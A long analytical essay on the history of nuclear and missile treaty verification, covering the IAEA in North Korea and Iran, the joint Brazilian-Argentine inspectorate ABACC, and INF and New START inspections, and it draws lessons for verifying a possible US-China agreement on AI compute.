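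The United States then opened talks with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, Western governments held that North Korea was still bound by the treaty, while North Korea claimed that it had left and had paused its exit only for the talks. In a letter that the United Nations circulated, North Korea's atomic energy minister told Blix that the dispute was political. The IAEA replied that it could not let the scope of its inspections depend on another country's negotiations. This was legally sound, but the agency had no way to gain access except through those negotiations.

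In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and mixed them up. Inspectors had wanted to record where each rod came from so they could work out how much plutonium the reactor had already produced. The amount that forms in a rod depends on its position and time in the reactor. According to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, the way North Korea removed the rods made the necessary tests impossible.

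The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant in return for two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, plus 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to let them determine how much plutonium it had already made until much of the new reactor project was complete.

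The inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years, but they could not check the rest of the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed that it owed only one more day of notice, because the rest had run out in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

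### Iran's 2015 deal

The IAEA's Board first referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. When Iran ignored the Council's demands to stop certain nuclear work, the Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium.

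The monitoring went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Instruments measured the enrichment level continuously, and the IAEA monitored Iran's uranium from the mines onwards. It also kept cameras and seals in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran would have struggled to build a secret plant because unrecorded centrifuges would have been hard to obtain. The proposals to track AI chips from the factory rely on the same logic.

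The deal also set deadlines for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. If the agency asked to visit one, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the agency's concerns. If they failed, the question went to a Joint Commission made up of Iran, the six other states and the European Union. The commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, which took the votes of any five of its eight members, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, its three European allies and the European Union had five votes, so Iran could not block a visit even with Russia and China on its side.

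If Iran still refused, any of the other states could start a process to restore the UN sanctions. The sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can usually block sanctions with its veto, but negotiators designed this process so that a veto would bring them back.

Critics of the deal said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. Later inspections suggest that cleaning up is difficult if the work involved nuclear material. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at three undeclared places in Iran and found traces of work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports. The same delay would be much more damaging in an AI agreement, because a developer could copy a model to another site and wipe the chips within a day.

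The United States left the deal in May 2018, though the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. President Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps an agreement because it would lose the benefits if its rival caught it cheating. Once American sanctions returned, Iran had much less to lose by cheating, and better monitoring could not have changed that.

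Iran waited a year before it began to abandon its own commitments. By February 2021 it had dropped them all, including the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" as a result, meaning the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on their earlier counts. Reinstalled cameras could show what happened from then on, but not how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime.

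In September 2023 Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Its safeguards agreement allowed this. The right is meant to let a state keep out individual inspectors it distrusts, but a state can also use it to weaken the whole inspection team.

Ordinary safeguards continued at the declared enrichment plants, so the agency had a good account of what Iran was doing there. It had no power to stop the enrichment, because these safeguards set no limit on how far a state may enrich uranium. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% (weapons-grade is about 90%), and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. At 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's "significant quantities".

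### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran called the resolution political. It also said the agency had found no evidence of diversion, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month.

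The strikes damaged the enrichment plants and left the agency with no information on how much uranium Iran has or where it is. The agency has never inspected one of the enrichment plants, at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran told the agency about this plant a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing started on the day of the planned visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

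In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and by the end of that month the 2015 deal's automatic procedure had restored the UN sanctions. Iran still did not reopen its bombed sites to inspectors, and Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions. In November the Board demanded that Iran account for the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

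The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published that June, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location in Iran. During the months it covers, the agency had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

A settlement seemed close in June. On 17 June, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over. The agency then announced inspections at a research reactor and a laboratory, but Iran did not let it in, according to a Persian version of the agency's November report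 published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with Russia, China and Niger against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action. When Grossi briefed the Council in October, both countries voted against putting the subject on the agenda. An AI agreement between the United States and China could not depend on the Council for enforcement either, since each country could veto any penalty against itself.

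By late November, Iran still had not reopened the bombed sites to inspectors. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Grossi had repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility.

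Iran has reason to fear that an accurate report of where its uranium is could help an attacker choose targets. The IAEA's Board has asked Director General Grossi for such a report, and one Board member, the United States, has twice bombed Iranian nuclear sites. This fear does not explain why Iran also keeps inspectors out of sites that the 2025 strikes left undamaged. The agency has offered to discuss Iran's safety and security concerns and to send inspectors back in stages. It has not found that Iran diverted uranium to a weapon, but it cannot rule this out.

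### Whether detection was worth anything without enforcement

Defenders of inspections can reply that detection bought time in all three countries. The clearest evidence comes from North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 led to the crisis that produced the Agreed Framework. For eight years, inspectors confirmed that the 8,000 fuel rods stayed in storage. North Korea began extracting plutonium from the rods within months of expelling the inspectors. In Iran, the 2015 deal kept the stock of enriched uranium small until 2019, a year after the United States left the deal.

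Iraq's case is less clear, because inspectors were able to map and dismantle what remained of the nuclear programme only after a war. NTI notes that the bombing had already destroyed many facilities and drawn Iraq's attention away from its nuclear work.

These failures also led to better rules. Iraq's hidden programme prompted the reforms that led to the Additional Protocol. North Korea's case showed that a few samples could disprove a declaration and set a precedent for using satellite images from member states as grounds for a special inspection.

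The benefit of delaying a cheat would depend on how quickly an AI inspectorate acted. In 1993, 51 days passed between Blix's formal request to North Korea and the Board's finding of non-compliance. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with almost three weeks to spare. The developer could then copy the model elsewhere, so closing the data centre would no longer stop anyone from using the model.

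## Brazil and Argentina: two rivals with a shared inspectorate

Since 1992, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors have checked nuclear sites in each other's countries. They work for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two governments run as equal partners. In *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* (2025), Tropepi and Danese, the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, call these reciprocal inspections unparalleled. ABACC is the closest precedent for an AI inspectorate that two rival states staff together.

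### Two secret enrichment programmes

Military governments ruled both countries for most of the period from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. The two countries competed for influence in South America and quarrelled for years over rival dams on the Paraná river. The historian Dunlap describes how the race to master every stage of nuclear fuel production sharpened this competition. Both countries rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so neither had to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

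Each then developed uranium enrichment in secret. Argentina built a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, that pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. It announced the plant in November 1983. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in a "parallel" programme, separate from the country's official, safeguarded one. In 1987 the president revealed that Brazil had enriched uranium. The air force had also dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test.

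An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, if its operators enrich the uranium further, material for a bomb. Neither Brazil nor Argentina could tell from outside which the other intended to make.

### From presidential visits to inspections

Brazil and Argentina had a draft agreement on nuclear cooperation as early as 1968, before the secret plants existed (Wilson Center, *Draft Argentinian-Brazilian Agreement in the Field of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, 1968). They did not sign an agreement until May 1980, after they had settled the dispute over the dams and while generals still governed both countries.

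Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. That November, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at the border, issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy and set up a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. They then began showing each other their most sensitive plants. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centrifuge site at Iperó, near São Paulo, in April 1988, and in November Sarney saw the laboratory at Ezeiza where Argentina had worked on separating plutonium.

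These visits verified very little, because a president touring a plant can't measure its uranium. But they ended the secrecy about where the plants were, and the officials who came along got to know the people they would later inspect. Each government had also told the other about its success with enrichment before announcing it publicly.

In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, closed the Cachimbo shaft in front of the press. Two months later, more than ten years after the 1980 agreement, he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, declared a common nuclear policy. According to *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the declaration created a common accounting system, began reciprocal inspections and opened negotiations with the IAEA.

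The bilateral agreement of July 1991 made the arrangement permanent. Both countries renounced nuclear weapons, as well as nuclear explosions for supposedly peaceful purposes such as digging canals. They kept the right to use nuclear reactors in submarines. The agreement created ABACC to run the Common System of Accounting and Control, which covers all nuclear material in both countries and works much like IAEA safeguards.

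The bilateral agreement took effect on 12 December 1991. The next day, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that gave the IAEA the right to check the nuclear material as well. That agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), has been in force since March 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA confirmed that the four-party agreement met the treaty's requirements.

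### How the two countries share control

A four-member commission governs ABACC, with two members from each country, so neither can outvote the other. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a secretariat under the commission with six Argentine officers, six Brazilian officers and eleven support staff. The two top officers, the Secretary and the Deputy, swap roles every year. An Argentine and a Brazilian jointly lead each of the four technical sections.

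This pairing makes it hard for either country to hide unfavorable findings, because someone from the other country sees the same evidence at every level. It also lets an accused country help decide what the agency concludes.

Each government nominates inspectors who already work in its nuclear industry. The commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. ABACC believes their industrial experience makes them more effective. That experience also helps them recognise valuable industrial secrets, and they return to their own country's nuclear industry after each visit.

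| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors available | 100 | 98 |
| Inspections | 112 | 119 |
| ABACC's own surveillance cameras | 47 | 45 |
| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 4,655 | 4,780 |

The 2025 figures on ABACC's website cover 75 facilities. The annual report for 2024 gives no budget, but it shows that the inspections need little labour. ABACC's inspectors spent 543 person-days at nuclear sites that year, including 61 extra visits to check the design of facilities. That is less than two years of full-time work for one person, since the four-party agreement counts 300 days as a year. Under the IAEA's rules, a single large plutonium plant could receive five times as many person-days. Brazil accounted for 387 of the 543 days, largely because inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power plant almost continuously for months while it moved spent fuel into dry storage.

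### An inspection from notice to report

When ABACC checks the yearly stocktaking at a Brazilian fuel factory, its operations section arranges the date in advance with the IAEA and the Brazilian authorities, because the operator has to prepare the material for counting. ABACC and the IAEA also carry out random inspections at fuel factories at short notice, and 17 of the 112 inspections in 2024 were unannounced.

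The secretariat calls in Argentine inspectors because the site is Brazilian, and the operations section briefs them. At the factory they usually meet an IAEA team and coordinate the joint inspection. They start by auditing the site's accounting records. Part-time inspectors need clear routines, and by the time *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (1997) appeared, ABACC had written a standard method for this audit, with forms. ABACC and the IAEA now use the same auditing software, which ABACC developed.

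The inspectors next choose containers at random and measure them with portable instruments. If both agencies want samples, they take them together from the same containers, so a later disagreement cannot come from testing different material. ABACC sends its samples to laboratories in Argentina and Brazil. It has also developed a technique for sampling uranium gas at enrichment plants by trapping it in small alumina pellets. Tropepi and Danese describe this technique as cheaper and less intrusive than older methods.

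The planning and evaluation section at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro studies the results. ABACC sends its inspection report to the IAEA, but each agency has to reach its own conclusion. If the section finds an anomaly, it informs the heads of the secretariat and proposes what to do. The commission then has to report the anomaly to both governments.

ABACC cannot punish anyone. If one country seriously breaches the bilateral agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The IAEA's Board of Governors can also make its own finding and report it to the Security Council, so a deadlock within ABACC would not stop the IAEA from acting. Both countries can reject individual IAEA inspectors, but only through ABACC.

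### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

The best-known dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and had put up panels that hid the centrifuges from view. Brazil said it had to protect an original design from industrial espionage. Some outside experts suspected that it wanted to hide how much the design drew on foreign technology.

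Inspectors can check such a plant partly by weighing and analysing the uranium that goes in and comes out. But pipes connect the centrifuges in long chains called cascades, and an operator who changed the piping could enrich uranium much further, or feed in undeclared uranium and take out the product unseen. The IAEA therefore wanted to look inside. It also had to consider that Iran, whose enrichment programme it was investigating at the time, could have demanded the same privileges.

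By the end of the year they had reached a compromise. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes and valves around them. The inspectors could look for connections that should not be there, but they still could not judge from the machines how much uranium the plant could enrich.

The operator of an AI data centre could ask for similar terms that let inspectors check the cables and the traffic between machines, but not the chips or the software. That would help only if the visible parts reveal enough about what the hidden parts are doing. For centrifuges they mostly do, because uranium has to enter and leave through pipes. But a forbidden training run may need very little traffic in or out of the building until someone copies the finished model.

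### No Additional Protocol, and fuel for a submarine

Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol, which would widen the IAEA's access beyond declared nuclear material. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new non-proliferation obligations until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarming. The protocol would also require Brazil to declare the factories that make its centrifuge parts. Argentina had not adopted the protocol by 2024 either.

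In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, agreed to treat the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol when considering sales of enrichment technology. This was a political concession, because two agencies checking the same declared sites still can't rule out undeclared nuclear activity elsewhere.

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine raises a further difficulty. The four-party agreement places submarine fuel under "special procedures" instead of the ordinary ones. Brazil must tell the IAEA about the plan through ABACC, promise not to use the fuel for weapons, and then agree with the IAEA on when the special procedures start and end. As under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may know how much fuel is involved but not the classified details.

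Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on these procedures in 2022. If the procedures were too loose, a state could move uranium into a naval programme and keep inspectors away from it for years. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would create the same loophole, and chips are easier to repurpose than reactor fuel sealed inside a submarine.

### Whether the agency or the politics ended the rivalry

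Tropepi and Danese credit ABACC with creating mutual trust and improving security in the region. In a 2021 resolution, the UN General Assembly also praised it as an effective way for two countries to build confidence.

Pereira (2017) puts more weight on the return to civilian rule. In her account, civilians gained influence over nuclear policy between 1983 and 1988 and brought the countries closer despite Brazil's parallel programme. From 1988 to 1991 civilians were firmly in charge and removed the remaining mistrust by turning cooperation into an institution.

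But the change began before the generals left power. Dunlap, in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, found that the two countries' nuclear officials made progress towards cooperation during what most historians regard as a hostile period. Their similar position in the world gave them a reason to work together, since foreign suppliers and the nuclear powers were pressing both countries to accept controls they resented.

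The order of events favours the political explanations. Before ABACC's first inspection, the presidents had already toured each other's secret plants and given up any claim to a bomb. Even ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* lists political commitment among the main reasons for the agency's credibility, along with its independence and both countries' support.

ABACC has probably done more to preserve trust between the two countries than to create it. Brazil has since built a commercial enrichment plant and started work on a nuclear submarine, and Argentina has not responded with a weapons programme. Regular inspections must make that restraint easier, although nobody knows what Argentina would have done without them. The agency has also survived many changes of government. The two ambassadors wrote their joint letter in August 2025 while their presidents, Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio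 Lula da Silva, were openly hostile to each other.

### How far the precedent reaches

At a conference in August 2026, ABACC (2026) presented its model as a possible reference for other regions. The United States and China could copy its structure fairly easily, but they would do so under much less favourable conditions.

Argentina and Brazil had small nuclear industries, and about half of the 75 facilities are laboratories, stores and other minor sites. A joint AI inspectorate would have to account for millions of chips, many of them held by competing private companies.

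Neither country had nuclear weapons, so inspectors could go almost anywhere without learning how to attack an arsenal. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections therefore posed little security risk to either side. American and Chinese inspectors, however, would visit data centres that may also serve the other side's armed forces.

The new civilian leaders had their own reasons to open the secret plants, since inspections helped them control programmes that their armed forces had started. The United States and China are not going through a similar political change, and neither faces strong outside pressure to accept controls, as Argentina and Brazil did from their foreign suppliers.

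The IAEA's role matters most to countries other than Brazil and Argentina. Two countries that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations, and their neighbours would have no way of knowing. The four-party agreement therefore requires the IAEA to make independent measurements. If the United States and China set up a joint AI agency, other governments would have to trust its findings unless a third body could check them, and no body that could do this for AI has the IAEA's experience or legal powers.

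That experience also let ABACC start quickly. It carried out its first inspections in 1992, within about a year of the bilateral agreement taking effect, because it could adopt methods that the IAEA had been developing for three decades. An AI agency could recruit staff just as fast, but it would have to invent much of its inspection method.

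## American and Soviet inspectors under the INF and START treaties

When the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile bases in 1988, they had to work out most of their methods themselves, whereas Brazil and Argentina could copy the IAEA's. Each government sent its own officers, escorted by the other's, rather than relying on a joint or international agency.

### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspections

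By then the United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history (Harahan, 1993). Soviet leaders saw inspections as a cover for spying, so the treaties of the 1970s mostly set limits on things that satellites could count.

Soviet policy on inspections changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, which let 35 states send small teams of officers to inspect one another's large military exercises. The host had no right to refuse. At the Reykjavik summit a month later, as NTI recounts, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspections of missiles.

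In 1987, American officials faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories and dropped their own demand for short-notice visits to any suspicious site. The INF Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed that December, allowed inspections only at listed sites.

In 1988 the two governments also tried out a way of measuring the size of nuclear tests, in the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it had never taken effect, partly because the Americans doubted they could verify it. They had to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion from its seismic waves, and an explosion of a given size produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others.

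Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans brought their equipment from home, and photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force loading 130,000 pounds of it.

The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole close to the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface send electrical pulses down it to measure how fast it shortens. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan said the experiments had shown the method was effective and not intrusive. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

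### What the INF Treaty allowed

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, about 2,700 in total, within three years. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. The *INF Treaty Text* (1987) provides for five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | When | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | The numbers of missiles and launchers at the listed sites |
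| Elimination | Whenever a side destroyed missiles | That it had followed the agreed procedure |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | That the missiles and related activities had gone |
| Short-notice | 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, for 13 years in all | Sites still on the list, and closed ones |
| Continuous | Day and night for up to 13 years | What left one factory on each side |

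The two countries had equal inspection rights, but the Soviet Union had to open 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while the United States had to open 31, mostly in Western Europe.

Each side could propose up to 200 people for its main list of inspectors, and the other side had 20 days to respond. The host could not prosecute inspectors or search their papers, but it could have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. On a short-notice visit, the inspectors named the site only after landing in the country, and the host then had nine hours to take them there.

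Inspectors could guard the exits and search any building or vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile or one of its stages. They were not allowed to inspect smaller spaces, and this limit protected many secrets unrelated to the treaty. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with an instant camera that made two prints, one for each side.

The treaty also made satellites more useful. Six times a year, for up to three years, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at one of its bases for long-range mobile missiles. The other side then had six hours to comply and display the missiles in the open.

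### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other side's factories. The Soviet team went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for American Pershing II missiles. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the inspectors checked every departing vehicle long enough to carry a banned missile.

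The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals. Its factory had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile banned by the INF Treaty. It still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed, and the two had stages that looked alike from the outside. The SS-25s left the factory by rail in sealed canisters, so the inspectors had to make sure none held an SS-20.

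American inspectors could weigh and measure each canister, and eight times a year they could have one opened. The United States also installed a large X-ray machine, CargoScan, to look inside the others. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts that in March 1990 a missile left the factory while the two sides were still arguing over whether the machine was ready. Secretary of State James Baker protested in person. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that officials believed this was the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty.

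Officials from both countries then agreed to change the machine and how it was operated in ways that met the Soviet concerns. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the scanner was working by the end of the month. Both governments wanted the treaty to succeed and were negotiating a larger one on long-range missiles, so neither had much to gain from prolonging the dispute.

The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991. An American count from the 1990s, published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 452 inspections by American teams, excluding the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, and 270 foreign teams escorted at American sites.

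### New START's running inventory

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one after the deadline would have proved a breach. The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons instead, so inspectors had to know how many each side had at any time. Under START I, signed in 1991, each missile of a given type was counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads. New START, in force from February 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one warhead.

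Every six months, the two countries exchanged a full set of data on their weapons and where they kept them. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers that inspectors could read on the weapon and look up in the database. If the database listed a missile at a different base from the one where inspectors found it, the country that owned it would have had to explain why.

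Between these exchanges, each side notified the other when, for example, a new missile left the factory or an old one went for destruction. The notifications went through permanent offices in Washington and Moscow called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. By April 2022 the two countries had exchanged 23,609 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, or almost six a day on average.

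Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" inspections of sites, such as storage facilities, that held only non-deployed weapons. START I had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the lower number did not weaken verification, because one Type One inspection checked data that had previously required two.

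START I named three suspect sites in each country for inspection. New START had no such list, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes. Inspectors could check whether a declaration was correct, but each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the declaration was complete. This was reasonable for large missiles, which need special bases and test flights, but it would be much less reassuring for a few thousand AI chips in an ordinary building.

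### Counting the warheads on one missile

Before a Type One inspection in Russia, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival, without naming the base to be inspected. The inspectors came from a list that Russia had already reviewed. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* also gave each side ten days to object to the type of aircraft the other proposed to use. After landing, the team leader named the base, which then had to stop moving its missiles.

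At the base, Russian officers told the team how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile only after hearing these numbers. The hosts covered each warhead and let the team count the covered shapes. If the hosts said an object under a cover was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. At the end, both sides signed a report, which recorded any question they had not settled.

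The order of these steps made cheating risky, because the base had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the team would pick. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks in a year would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them, by the sampling formula used earlier for plutonium stores. Twenty picks over two years would have an 88% chance. If only 1% of the missiles carried extra warheads, ten picks would have a 10% chance.

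An excess that small would have mattered little between two countries with about 1,500 deployed warheads each. But a few forbidden training runs among thousands of legal ones could matter a great deal, so an AI inspectorate would have to sample more heavily.

### How the inspections ended

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the two had carried out 294 in total by early 2019. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

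The New START inspections never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

Russia kept sending data, and that September it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. According to the Arms Control Association, the U.S. government then told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, though it thought Russia had probably been under it at the end of the year. Each side could still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections neither could count the warheads on a missile.

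In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not allow American inspections while the United States and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases. By March Russia had stopped sending notifications. The United States then withheld its own data and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits.

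New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) noted that the two largest nuclear arsenals had no legal limits for the first time in more than half a century. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026".

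### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

New START's inspectors counted covered objects on missiles, and the treaty did not require either side to dismantle the warheads it removed. To verify dismantlement, inspectors would have to measure the nuclear material itself. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, but a full record of them could reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by processing the detector's data inside a closed box.

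The best-known attempt was the Trilateral Initiative of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries were removing plutonium from their weapons programmes and considered letting the IAEA verify it while its form was still secret. They could not show the plutonium to the agency's inspectors, because the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make nuclear weapons.

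According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the system they designed would check three things: whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and how much there was. The gamma rays answer the first two questions, because each isotope has its own energies and weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93% plutonium-239. For the third, a detector counts neutrons. Another isotope, plutonium-240, splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts, and the rate of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. Then

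total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ its share of the plutonium

If the neutrons indicate 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that it makes up 6% of the plutonium, the container holds 2 kg. The inspector would see none of these figures. If the agreed minimum were 1.5 kg, the box would show only that the container had passed.

Both sides have to trust the box, whichever of them builds it. The host worries that it might store or transmit secret data, while the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to give the expected answer whatever the container holds. The inspector also cannot take the box home afterwards to check it, since it might still contain the secret measurements. Monitoring devices for AI chips would raise the same problems.

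One remedy is to make several identical boxes and let the inspector randomly choose one for the measurement and another to take apart. If the host rigged only one box in ten, the inspector would have a one-in-ten chance of using it, but rigging all ten would give the inspector a chance to find the fault in whichever box they opened. Designers prefer simple electronics because a subtle fault in a complicated chip might still escape notice.

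Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing the device together. In June 2009 they tested two prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). They swapped roles, so the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They used no real warhead, because Britain could not have shown one to Norway.

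Verification depends on people as well as equipment. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain rehearsed the dismantling of a warhead, with people playing the hosts and the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from a later account by Los Alamos scientists that confidence in the process could be "easily disrupted". Rivals would presumably be more suspicious than these two close allies.

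A positive result would show only that a container held enough of the right plutonium. To know that the plutonium came from a particular warhead, inspectors would have to use seals and cameras to track it from the missile to the container. The Trilateral Initiative ended before either country had placed any plutonium under the system. Russian and American scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no arms treaty has yet relied on such a system.

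### Disputes without a neutral judge

The American inspectors worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, which Reagan set up inside the Defense Department. The agency also escorted Soviet teams in the United States, and one of its first deputy directors, chosen by the head of the FBI, was responsible for counterintelligence. Because the agency both sent and received inspectors, it had to consider how any demand it made at a Soviet base would look if the Soviet Union made the same demand in Utah.

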